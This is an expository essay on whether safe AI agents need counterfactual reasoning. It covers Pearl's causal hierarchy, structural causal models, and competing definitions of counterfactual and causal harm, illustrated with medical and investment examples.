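# Does a safe agent need counterfactual reasoning, or is predicting the effects of its actions enough?

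## Three levels of causal question, and why experiments cannot settle the third

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who died after an operation would have lived without it, or whether a driver would have missed a cyclist by braking a second earlier. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have long been interested in such judgments, and over the past half century statisticians and computer scientists have given them an exact mathematical form. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: which things tend to occur together, what happens if somebody acts, and what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

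Several proposals for safe AI agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) use the language of the third level in their definitions. One says that an agent harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Others define blame, bad incentives, or an agent's readiness to let people switch it off in similar terms. Researchers agree that a safe agent must predict the effects of its actions, but they disagree about whether it must also reason about what would have happened otherwise. The disagreement matters in practice because even perfect experiments usually cannot settle such questions.

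### The three levels

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the upper two levels with an example about aspirin, which can be extended to the first. Suppose we have a record of many people's headaches and of who took aspirin. "How likely is a headache to be gone by noon among those who took it?" is a level-one question, because it asks about association. It is written P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases in which x occurred.

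Level-two questions are about intervention, such as whether a person's headache will go if they take an aspirin now. They are written P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks a variable that somebody sets by action. The answer can differ from the level-one answer because people who choose to take aspirin may have worse headaches to begin with. A randomised trial deals with this by choosing at random who takes the tablet.

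Suppose a woman has taken the aspirin and her headache has gone. Whether it would have gone anyway is a level-three, or counterfactual, question. It concerns the same headache under two incompatible actions, only one of which took place.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the same levels with a lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women in the United States sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. One of them is Juanita, aged 55. Predicting whether she will develop diabetes, given that she has started on the drug, is forecasting. Inferring whether she took Lipitor in the past, given that she has diabetes, is backcasting. Both are level one. Deciding whether she should start taking the drug is level two, because she needs two forecasts, one for each choice. Attribution, which is level three, comes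 afterwards: she took 80 milligrams a day for three years and became diabetic, so did Lipitor cause it? Dawid and Musio point out that this last question is odd, because we already know that she took the drug and has the disease, and only the relation between the two facts is uncertain.

### Structural causal models

All these questions have definite answers inside a structural causal model, the basis of Pearl's theory. The model has four parts: the studied variables; background variables, or noise, that stand for everything outside the model; a function that gives each studied variable's value from its direct causes and its noise; and a probability distribution over the noise. Once the noise is fixed for one patient, the functions determine every other value. To represent an action, we replace a variable's function with a constant.

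The potential outcome Y(a) is the value the outcome Y would take for a given patient under action a. Each patient has one potential outcome for every available action, but we can observe only one of them. A question is on level three if it relates two potential outcomes of the same patient, or relates one of them to what the patient actually did or suffered under a different action. A question can involve a potential outcome without being on level three. For example, the share of patients for whom Y(a) is recovery is P(recovery | do(a)), which a trial measures.

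Bareinboim and colleagues invent a hospital in which the levels give different answers. A quarter of its patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95 per cent have hypertension, a symptom no other patient has. Doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of patients with hypertension and 10 per cent of those without it. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

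If every patient took the drug, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if none did. The hospital's records show the opposite pattern, with 74 per cent of treated patients surviving against 32 per cent of untreated patients, because the doctors tend to give the drug to the patients who do well on it.

Working out whether the drug would have saved the patients who died without it takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. In abduction, we infer the noise from what happened. A quarter of all patients are resistant, but only about 2 per cent of the untreated dead are, since most resistant patients got the drug and most of those who didn't get it survived. In the action step, we change the equation for treatment so that these patients receive the drug. In prediction, we recompute the outcome. Only resistant patients survive on the drug, so about 2 per cent of the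 untreated dead would have lived.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the procedure can answer level-one questions without the action step and level-two questions without the abduction step. Level-three questions need both steps. According to *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025), abduction is the step that takes the most work, because it requires running the model backwards, from outcomes to the noise that could have produced them. It works only if the observations carry enough information about the noise.

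### The same experiments, opposite counterfactuals

The people who invented the hospital example chose its equations. A real researcher has to infer the equations from data, which may not determine them. Bareinboim and colleagues show how badly data can fail to do so, using a small example adapted from one of Pearl's.

Half of the patients who take a certain drug recover and half die, and the same is true of patients who don't take it. Two quite different models fit these facts. In both, the only randomness in the outcome comes from one fair coin toss per patient, made before treatment.

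| Model | Coin | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert drug | Heads | Recovers | Recovers |
| Inert drug | Tails | Dies | Dies |
| Save-or-kill drug | Heads | Recovers | Dies |
| Save-or-kill drug | Tails | Dies | Recovers |

Under either model, a trial of any size finds half the patients alive in each arm. For a patient who took the drug and died, abduction shows in both models that the coin landed tails. When we keep that coin result and recompute the outcome without the drug, the patient still dies if the drug is inert but recovers if it is the save-or-kill drug. The probability that this patient would have lived without the drug is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

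A bigger trial would not help. If the drug is inert, some patients would recover with or without it, and others would die with or without it. Swapping the untreated outcomes of one patient from each group gives a model in which the drug saves the first and kills the second, but the expected number of survivors in each arm is unchanged. Repeating the swap for more pairs gives a family of models between the two extremes. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) constructs such a family, in which the share of patients the drug saves can be anything below a half without changing the experimental results.

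A researcher could give a headache patient the drug one month and withhold it the next, though this is impossible with a fatal disease. Even for headaches, the comparison assumes that the noise is the same in both months, and Dawid and Musio think it more natural to let potential outcomes vary from one occasion to another. Finding out what the coin stands for is more promising. If it were a gene, a trial that tested patients for it would distinguish the two models. Otherwise, extra measurements usually narrow the range of possible answers but don't reduce it to one.

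### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the main theorem of the chapter Bareinboim and Correa wrote with Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard, shows that the example is typical, though it looks contrived. For almost every structural causal model, the complete set of answers at one level does not determine all the answers at the level above. A quantity is "identifiable" if one can compute it from a stated kind of data and stated assumptions, with no further guess about the mechanism. Experiments alone, even every conceivable experiment with unlimited subjects, therefore almost never make all counterfactual quantities identifiable.

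"Almost" has a technical sense here. It applies to models that share a fixed set of variables, each with finitely many values, and have no causal loops. Models that agree on every level-three question count as one, and each model then corresponds to a point in a region of finite-dimensional space. The models in which one level collapses into a lower one have zero volume in that region, much as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution, roughly one that does not concentrate probability on special points, therefore has probability zero of being one of them.

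Level two never collapses into level one, but level three does collapse into level two in some models, even though the theorem gives such models probability zero. Deterministic models are the plainest case. If every treated patient recovers and every untreated patient dies, then both potential outcomes of each patient are settled. Nature and engineers need not pick systems from a smooth distribution, so the theorem by itself cannot show that a particular system is typical. Ibeling and Icard close part of this gap by proving a version in which the collapsing models are negligible in a topological sense. It follows that no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to license counterfactual inference in general. A researcher might be studying a system in which level three does collapse and be unable to confirm it by experiment, because a long run of recoveries could also occur if the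 death rate were slightly above zero.

Under the theorem, the levels are distinct if experiments leave even one counterfactual question unanswered, so experiments may still answer many others. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) shows which counterfactual probabilities can be inferred from experiments, given knowledge of which variables do not directly affect which others.

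Dawid and Musio give a case that needs only arithmetic. Survival under compulsory treatment is an average over the people who would have taken the drug anyway and those who would not. A trial gives the overall figure, ordinary records give the figure for the willing, and subtraction gives the figure for the rest. In the invented hospital, about 5 per cent of untreated patients would have survived on the drug, and calculating this requires no guess about mechanisms. But subtraction is not enough when the question is restricted to untreated patients who died. The earlier answer of 2 per cent came from the equations, and data on treatment and survival alone would fit anything from 0 to about 7 per cent.

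The theorem also applies only to people who have nothing but data. Bareinboim and colleagues note that in parts of physics and molecular biology, people know the mechanisms and can work out counterfactuals from them. The same is true of some software. The essay *What is a counterfactual?* uses the example of a game with random elements. To find out how a round would have gone after a different move, one has to know whether the game would have used "the same" die roll or a fresh one. Someone with the source code and the stored rolls can look this up.

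### What stays the same in the imagined world

Outside software there is often nothing to look up. The three-step procedure carries the inferred noise into the imagined world unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual in a structural causal model by this procedure, and cautions that the answers depend strongly on how the noise enters the model. Suppose the imagined world gets a fresh coin toss instead. The patient who took the drug and died would then have had an even chance of surviving without it. This is a third answer from the same trial. Dawid has proposed models of roughly this kind, in which some variables carry over between the worlds and chance works separately in each.

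Dawid and Musio call the choice of which variables to carry over into the counterfactual "a matter of imagination rather than science". In their example, several American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs that arose because the companies kept quiet about the dangers of smoking. Had the companies spoken up, many people would have stopped smoking and lived longer, and their longer lives might have cost the health services more. On that reckoning, the silence saved the states money. The claim for damages makes sense only if we imagine people who are healthier but live exactly as long as they actually did, even though lifespan is itself an effect of what the companies chose to do.

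Two papers depart more radically from the usual approach. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes that approach as keeping the background conditions and changing the causal laws, and develops an alternative. Park, Yang and Icard (2026) reject the ladder altogether in *Counterfactual spaces*. They treat intervention and counterfactual as independent, so that either can occur without the other, and let the actual and counterfactual worlds share as much or as little as one likes. In their example, a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. Whether she would have passed if somebody had forced her to attend is a different question from whether she would have passed if she had simply turned up, because a student who turns up may be keener from the start.

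The drug example still holds, because it relies only on the fact that trials never show both outcomes for one patient. But a level-three answer depends on a stipulation as well as on unseen mechanisms. A designer can accept a stipulation if someone writes it down.

### Three uses of the word "counterfactual"

Writers on causation and on AI safety use "counterfactual" to mean three different things, only one of which is necessarily a level-three question.

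Some people use "counterfactual" to mean a supposition about the future. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid recalls a conference on "counterfactual prediction" that was really about using data to work out what would happen if one did something. He calls such suppositions hypotheticals and reserves "counterfactual" for those that contradict a known fact. Questions about what would happen if one did something are level-two questions.

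Others are about the same case, given what happened, as with Juanita and her diabetes, and these are level three. Tense is a useful clue but not a reliable test. Before anyone takes the drug, a doctor can ask how likely it is that a patient will die with it and would have lived without it. This question is about the future and contradicts no fact, but it combines two outcomes of which only one can occur, and the trial above could not answer it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures the expected harm of an action by a probability of this form.

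The word "counterfactual" can also mean a training or planning setup designed to differ from the real world. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes agents that work out the best action in an altered model of the world and then perform it in the real one. The causal models in that paper are, in Holtman's words, "*agent specifications*, not theories about the world". The designer specifies the altered world, so nobody has to discover what it would have been like.

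*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a question-answering AI, or oracle, that earns reward only in erasure events, which are random occasions when the system hides the answer from everyone and scores it automatically. The paper calls the result a prediction about a counterfactual world in which nobody saw the answer. But erasures do sometimes happen, so the oracle learns from ordinary data about them. If they happen at random, those data amount to an experiment, so the oracle's question belongs to level two. The notation can obscure this, because *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the same oracle with a twin network, a diagram that shows the actual and imagined worlds side by side and that Dawid and Musio use for attribution.

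### Who would need the answer

A claim that safety requires counterfactuals also leaves open who must do the reasoning. The obvious candidate is the agent at the moment it acts. Level-two predictions are enough for it to choose between its options by their likely results, given what it knows about its circumstances. Dawid and Musio argue that counterfactual concepts are needed only for attribution, not for studying the effects of actions. Level-two predictions are no longer enough if the agent's own goal contains a level-three quantity.

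Whether a safe agent needs counterfactual reasoning depends on the objective its designer chooses. Richens and colleagues distinguish a factual objective, which scores only the action taken and the outcome that occurred, from one that also penalizes the agent for counterfactual harm. The designer can calculate the factual score from data alone, but needs the causal model, or assumptions in its place, to calculate the score that includes counterfactual harm.

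An auditor judges a case after it is over. Courts sometimes use what they call the "but for" test, which asks whether Juanita would have developed diabetes but for the Lipitor. The auditor still has to choose the comparison, which might be no Lipitor, 40 milligrams instead of 80, or two years instead of three. In the Pfizer litigation, the court was willing to consider that the 80-milligram dose can cause diabetes, but found that the plaintiffs could not show that it had done so in their individual cases. Even good predictions by the agent would not have settled whether the drug caused diabetes in those cases.

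Finally, a concept may have a counterfactual definition even though no one who uses it computes a counterfactual. The erasure oracle is close to an example. It is meant to give an answer suited to a world in which nobody reads it, but its designer needs only a random device and a scoring rule, and the oracle needs only to predict. So a counterfactual definition of harm does not show that an agent must reason counterfactually to avoid causing harm. Richens and colleagues claim that the agent must, so they need an argument about what agents without such reasoning will do.

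## Harm as being worse off than one would have been

Richens and colleagues begin their argument with an imaginary disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment 80 per cent of patients survive, so an agent that scores treatments by survival rates them equally.

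Doctors systematically favour treatment 1, according to Richens and colleagues. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, whereas some of the people who die after treatment 2 would have. If a safe agent ought to share the doctors' preference, it must consider more than survival rates.

### A formula for harm

Philosophers call the idea behind this preference the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Since "not performing it" could mean many things, Richens and colleagues compare the action with a chosen default action, which might be a placebo for a medicine or standard care for a careless doctor.

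Suppose an agent takes action a, the outcome is y, and the default action is a₀. The harm is then

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y(a₀) = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(a₀, y*) − U(a, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the person might have had under the default action. U is her utility, a number for how well off she is. The probability takes into account what actually happened to her, so computing it requires abduction. The "max" keeps only the outcomes in which she would have been better off. Averaging h over the outcomes that the action might produce gives the action's expected harm, which an agent can calculate before acting. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

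In applying the formula to the two treatments, survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and the default is no treatment. The model gives patients three independent traits. Half are robust enough to recover unaided, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Half of the patients who die on treatment 2 were robust and would have survived without it, so the expected harm to a patient who dies on it is 0.5. A fifth of the patients given treatment 2 die, so its expected harm overall is 0.1. None of the patients who die on treatment 1 were robust, so its expected harm is zero.

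| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Live, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0 | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 0 | 10% |

For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points, which is also the gain in survival over no treatment. In general, the difference in expected utility between any action and the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for equal extra benefit. A trial can measure the difference in expected utility, but usually not the expected benefit and harm separately.

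To make an agent weigh harm separately from benefit, Richens and colleagues replace U with a harm-penalised utility, U − λh, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 2, for example, needs at least three units of benefit to justify one unit of harm. Treatment 1 still scores 0.8, while treatment 2 drops to 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ chooses treatment 1.

The survival rates alone are consistent with either treatment harming between 0 and 20 per cent of its patients. In the story, however, treatment 1 either cures or does nothing and treatment 2 either cures or kills, and these added facts determine how many patients each one harms.

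### An assistant that manages money

A second example compares harm aversion with risk aversion, the usual way of making an agent cautious. Alice invests $80 in the stock market, where her expected return is $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. The default is to leave her investment unchanged.

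An assistant that maximises Alice's average return multiplies her investment by 20. If she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty for the variance of her return. It still enlarges the investment if the penalty is small, and cancels the investment if the penalty is larger. No size of penalty makes it choose the clever trade, although that trade leaves Alice $10 better off whatever the market does. The penalty covers all the variation in her return, including the part the market would have caused anyway.

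The harm-averse assistant ignores that part. The trade does no harm, whereas multiplying the investment by 20 causes an expected harm of about $158. Cancelling lowers Alice's average return by only $20, but its expected harm is about $51, because she would often have received far more than $80 from the market. This assistant never cancels. It chooses the trade if λ is above about 12 but still multiplies her stake by 20 below that, so harm aversion does not remove the need for risk aversion.

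The counterfactual is easier to establish in this example than in medicine, where no record shows how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. If the assistant's trades are too small to move prices, anyone can look up the market's return afterwards and work out what Alice would have earned. A score that used this return could penalise harm without any guess about hidden noise.

### What the theorems claim

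Richens and colleagues argue that no factual objective is safe in general, even one designed to produce the same caution, for instance by having human reviewers mark down deaths that follow treatment 2. Their theorems depend on four premises.

The person's utility must be outcome dependent, meaning neither of two actions is better regardless of how things turn out. This is a mild condition. In the medical example, it would fail if a patient preferred dying after treatment to surviving without it.

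The objective must be factual, and its designer may not revise it when the world changes. The agent may still retrain for any length of time.

The outcome distribution must shift, which means a change in how outcomes depend on the action and on background noise. The theorems prove that a damaging shift exists but do not give its probability.

The theorems count harm only when an action is strictly harmful, meaning that some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent could maximise it and still take a strictly harmful action. The harm-penalised utility is never a strictly harmful objective when λ is positive, because the less harmful alternative always scores higher.

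Theorem 3 says that if an agent maximises the person's own expected utility, and that utility is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action, some shift makes the objective strictly harmful. Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective, provided there are two non-default actions. If Theorem 4 is right, an AI health assistant could behave well in every test, go into wide use, and later start choosing needlessly harmful treatments even after full retraining.

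The proof of Theorem 4 relies on the same gap as the example of the inert drug and the save-or-kill drug. Suppose the survival rate is 50 per cent without treatment, on drug A and on drug B. Drug B kills 25 per cent of patients, all of whom would have lived without it, and saves another 25 per cent. Drug A harms 10 per cent of patients in the north of the country and 40 per cent in the south, and in each region it saves as many as it harms. An agent that must prescribe one of them should choose A in the north and B in the south. But the survival rates are the same in both regions, so a factual objective must rank the drugs the same way in both. If it favours A, it is strictly harmful in the south, and if it favours B, it is strictly harmful in the north. If it ranks them equally, it permits the wrong choice in both regions.

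### Where the theorems are weak

Theorem 4 is false unless the agent has to prescribe one of the drugs. The proof includes this restriction, but the statement of the theorem does not. Consider an agent that earns reward only for taking the default action, which is to leave the patient untreated. Its objective is factual, and the default action never causes harm, because patients who receive it cannot be worse off than they would have been under it. No shift can therefore make the objective strictly harmful. The agent would be useless, since it would leave every patient untreated even if a perfect cure became available, but the definition of strict harm does not rule this out.

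Another weakness of Theorem 3 is that an agent that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only when two actions have exactly the same expected utility. If treatment 2 saved one more patient in a million than treatment 1, giving it would no longer be strictly harmful. Most people would still object to killing a tenth of patients for so small a gain, but to express that objection we have to choose a value for λ, which the definition of strict harm was meant to make unnecessary.

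The more serious difficulty is that the harm-averse agent needs knowledge that no data can supply. It prescribes correctly in both regions only because Richens and colleagues assume that it has the correct structural causal model for each. With only the data its factual rival has, it would find no difference between north and south. If it had to prescribe one of the drugs, it too would have to treat the two regions alike and would be strictly harmful in one of them. In the theorem, both agents get new data, but only the harm-averse agent is also given the correct causal model.

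A designer who knew the mechanism could also build it into a factual objective. In the original example, subtracting λ/2 from the score for each death after treatment 2 gives an expected score of 0.8 − 0.1λ, which equals the harm-penalised utility. The agent avoids the harmful treatment without reasoning about counterfactuals, because the designer has already worked out that half of the patients who died would otherwise have lived.

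This solution fails if the facts change. Suppose the allergy came to affect only people who were robust enough to recover unaided. Treatment 2 would still kill 20 per cent of patients, but all of them would have lived without it, so the deduction should double. Richens and colleagues want agents to be able to retrain without anyone adjusting their objectives, and the harm-penalised utility allows this because it separates a value judgment, λ, from the facts about who would have recovered. Somebody still has to discover the new fact about the allergy and tell either the agent or its designer.

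Richens and colleagues accept that the true model will rarely be available in complex settings. They suggest using the largest harm consistent with the trial data instead, which guarantees that no action exceeds the chosen ratio of harm to benefit. But this largest value is 20 per cent for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, so the cautious agent cannot tell them apart.

They also point out that people reason about counterfactuals with imperfect models, and that deep learning systems have begun to do so too. One such system generates the brain scan that a patient with multiple sclerosis would have without the disease. An approximate model may well be good enough when it captures something real about the mechanism, but a model that the agent has learned only from survival figures cannot help in the north and the south.

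If an AI has its own causal model, an overseer would want to know what that model implies about harm. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), outsiders can use an AI's observed behaviour to put bounds on how much harm it expects its decisions to cause. The harm it expects may differ from the harm it actually causes, because its causal model may be wrong.

### A lower dose of aripiprazole

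Richens and colleagues apply their method to the drug aripiprazole, using a published model based on several randomised trials in schizoaffective patients. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose, measured on a standard rating scale. The default dose is zero. Average improvement is greatest at 19.3 milligrams a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 milligrams. An agent can avoid 90 per cent of the expected harm by choosing a dose that gives up 2 per cent of the improvement.

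Those percentages are reductions in an already small harm. At 19.3 milligrams, the most effective dose, the published parameters imply an average improvement of 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Removing 90 per cent of that harm lowers the average improvement by about 0.2 points, or roughly 45 points for each point of harm avoided. Richens and colleagues defend large values of λ on the ground that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm, but the ratio at the most effective dose is already about 2,000 to one.

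The harm figure also depends on keeping a patient's sampling noise the same in the imagined world. With fresh noise, more patients would count as worse off on the drug. The calculation shows that a harm penalty can change a decision and that an agent can easily compute the penalty once it has the equations. But the calculation is weak evidence about whether patients should take less aripiprazole, because it measures utility only as improvement in symptoms and leaves out side effects.

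### Choosing the default action

Richens and colleagues treat the default action as part of the question, without giving a rule for choosing it, and show that ordinary talk about harm often implies a default. If a doctor does nothing when guidelines require treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1, and a patient who dies may have suffered harm. The natural default for a passer-by with no duty of care is to do nothing, so a passer-by who does nothing has failed to help but has done no harm.

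They compare choosing a default action to choosing a control group in a trial, since both set the baseline for comparison. But changing the default action can change which treatment is the least harmful, as it does in the same model of the two treatments, whereas a different control group changes the size of every treatment's average effect but never which treatment has the largest.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
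|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0 |

If treatment 2 is standard care and is used as the default, a harm-averse agent prefers it to treatment 1, whereas the doctors prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues would reply that no treatment is the right baseline for asking about a drug's intrinsic harm, even if guidelines recommend the drug. That may be so, but then getting the intuitive answer depends largely on a judgment about the right baseline.

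In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) also object to that baseline. If the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and they think it would therefore prefer no treatment to treatment 2, against all medical practice. The objection is sound for an agent that only minimises harm. But an agent with a harm-penalised utility scores treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment at 0.5, so it withholds treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

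A default that changes with current practice causes a further problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe a hypothetical case with three options for latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

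At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, regardless of how each patient's outcomes under the different treatments are related. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so the hospital would then return to no treatment under the same rule.

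An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility cannot get into such a cycle, because it switches only if expected utility rises by enough to outweigh the harm, and expected utility cannot keep rising and return to its starting point. But if we score the six possible outcomes from one (death) to six (a cure without side effects), all three options have the same expected utility, so a harm-averse hospital would keep whichever option it already used.

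*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends counterfactual harm to sequences of decisions and treats the baseline differently. It compares two actions and counts the people who do worse under the one that is better on average. This count shows losses that an average hides, but with more than two actions, someone still has to choose which two to compare.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend interventionist harm instead, meaning a worse expected outcome under one action than under another. A trial can measure it, and its ranking of actions is never circular once the utilities are fixed. But it doesn't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, the example Richens and colleagues began with, because both have the same expected outcome.

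How much this matters depends on what doctors can find out beforehand. If they could test for the allergy, treatment 2 would be interventionally harmful to allergic patients, because half of them survive untreated and none survive the drug. An agent that only predicted the effects of its actions would then withhold the drug from them. The level-two definition leaves out harm to people whom nobody can identify in advance. Whether such harm should affect a decision is disputed. Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided", while *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends it as coherent.

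### Harm as causing a bad outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the companion paper to *Quantifying Harm*, challenges the comparative account itself. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces the outcome before another can. In a similar example, a military drone mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel camp and bombs it when the rebels were about to kill everyone there.

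Beckers and colleagues deal with such cases through actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. Their definition starts from the "but for" test, but lets us hold some facts at their actual values while we change the action. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he had already died of a heart attack. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

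On their account, an action harms a person if two conditions hold. The outcome must be worse than a default utility, roughly the level of well-being the person could expect. And taking that action instead of some alternative must have caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The default utility distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect any, so his utility is not below the default and he has not been harmed. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher, and keeping the clubs would harm him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects tips. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts by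 changing the default action.

Their example of an autonomous car shows how such a definition could clarify a dispute. The car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and slightly injures its driver, Bob. Bob would have been injured more seriously if the car had done nothing, but the definition still counts the manoeuvre as harmful. The manufacturer can appeal to an optional condition that excludes cases in which the alternative would have been worse. Bob can answer that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved to safety. The definition cannot settle the argument, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives to consider.

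Richens and colleagues handle preemption with a path-specific version of their formula, which counts only the effects an action has through chosen causal routes. Suppose Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have. To find the direct harm, we imagine that Alice does not rob Bob and that Eve still doesn't either, as in the actual case, so Bob keeps his property. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because the theory has no rule for choosing which routes to count.

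Richens and colleagues consider the freedom necessary. In one of their cases, a thief steals one dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing two. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The same causal equations describe both cases, yet most of us would say the thief harmed Bob and might hesitate to say the shooter harmed the captive. If so, no formula that uses only the equations and utilities can give both answers.

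They also argue that the rival definition classifies some harmless choices as harmful. A soldier is drowning while two enemy marksmen watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed the fact that the first marksman did not fire and suppose that the officer had attempted a rescue, the second marksman would not have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. Under the definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, although no choice of the officer's could have saved him. The optional condition makes no difference, because a rescue attempt would have ended equally badly, not worse.

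Measuring harm against a default utility can also miss a real harm. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob ends up as well off as he expected to be, so under this definition the theft did not harm him unless we set the default higher than anything he had reason to expect. This is a good objection, since most people would want to punish Alice whatever Eve did afterwards.

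For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of a cured patient and calculate that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. The 16 per cent are the people who die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that we would normally call treatment 1 less effective for these people, not harmful to them, since they would have died without it. They add that checking every alternative and every set of facts to hold fixed becomes impractical in large models, and that the alternatives cannot be enumerated when the dose is continuous. Beckers and colleagues expect most models used to judge harm to be small enough for these checks.

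The rival definition also requires level-three reasoning, because it too asks how the same case would have gone under a different action. In the Batman example, the story includes all the information needed to answer that question. In the treatment example, calculating the 16 per cent figure requires knowing how often the same patient would die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues get this frequency by assuming that the two treatments work independently. If exactly the same patients would die on either treatment, the figure would be zero, even though the survival rates would be unchanged.

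## Whether it is rational to care about what would have happened

A penalty for counterfactual harm makes an agent's choices depend on outcomes that never occur. The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) argue in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that only the likely results of each available action should count, and that patients will suffer if doctors weigh anything else. If they are right, an agent that predicts the effects of its actions well has all the causal knowledge it needs to choose well.

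### The case for expected outcomes alone

Dawid and Senn consider a disease from which 49 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it. A doctor who cannot tell one patient from another should treat them all, because no other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries. If doses are scarce, they should go first to the patients whose chance of recovery they raise most.

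The doctor might still want to know whether the treatment would cure a particular patient or prevent their recovery. Dawid and Senn compare this to an unmeasured characteristic, such as a gene. If the doctor cannot observe the gene, guessing at it doesn't help, because averaging over its possible values just gives the overall recovery rates. They think the same is true of potential outcomes.

But this argument assumes that recovery is all that matters, which the other side denies. Suppose preventing one recovery is three times as bad as causing one is good. The average score then depends on the number of recoveries caused and the number prevented, which the recovery rates alone do not determine.

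Their main objection is ethical. Choosing treatments by recovery rates produces the most recoveries, so any rule that leads to different decisions must produce fewer. In one of their examples, a trial combined with records of what men choose for themselves shows that the treatment cures 49 per cent of men and prevents another 21 per cent from recovering. A doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit withholds the treatment, because three times 21 is 63, which is more than 49. The recovery rate is then 21 per cent instead of 49.

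On the same figures, 70 per cent of the men recover if each chooses for himself, because the treatment can help only the men who would choose it. Dawid and Senn can cite this result in support of their recommendation to observe a feature such as the patient's choice and use it to improve the prediction, rather than to estimate how much harm the treatment does.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the point about lost lives more generally in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, though they say they are not promoting either approach. A policy-maker who wants as few deaths as possible chooses the treatment with the lowest death rate. One who gives extra weight to counterfactual harm is in effect minimising deaths under additional constraints. Those constraints can never lower the minimum, so when the outcome is death, a counterfactual rule generally leads to more deaths.

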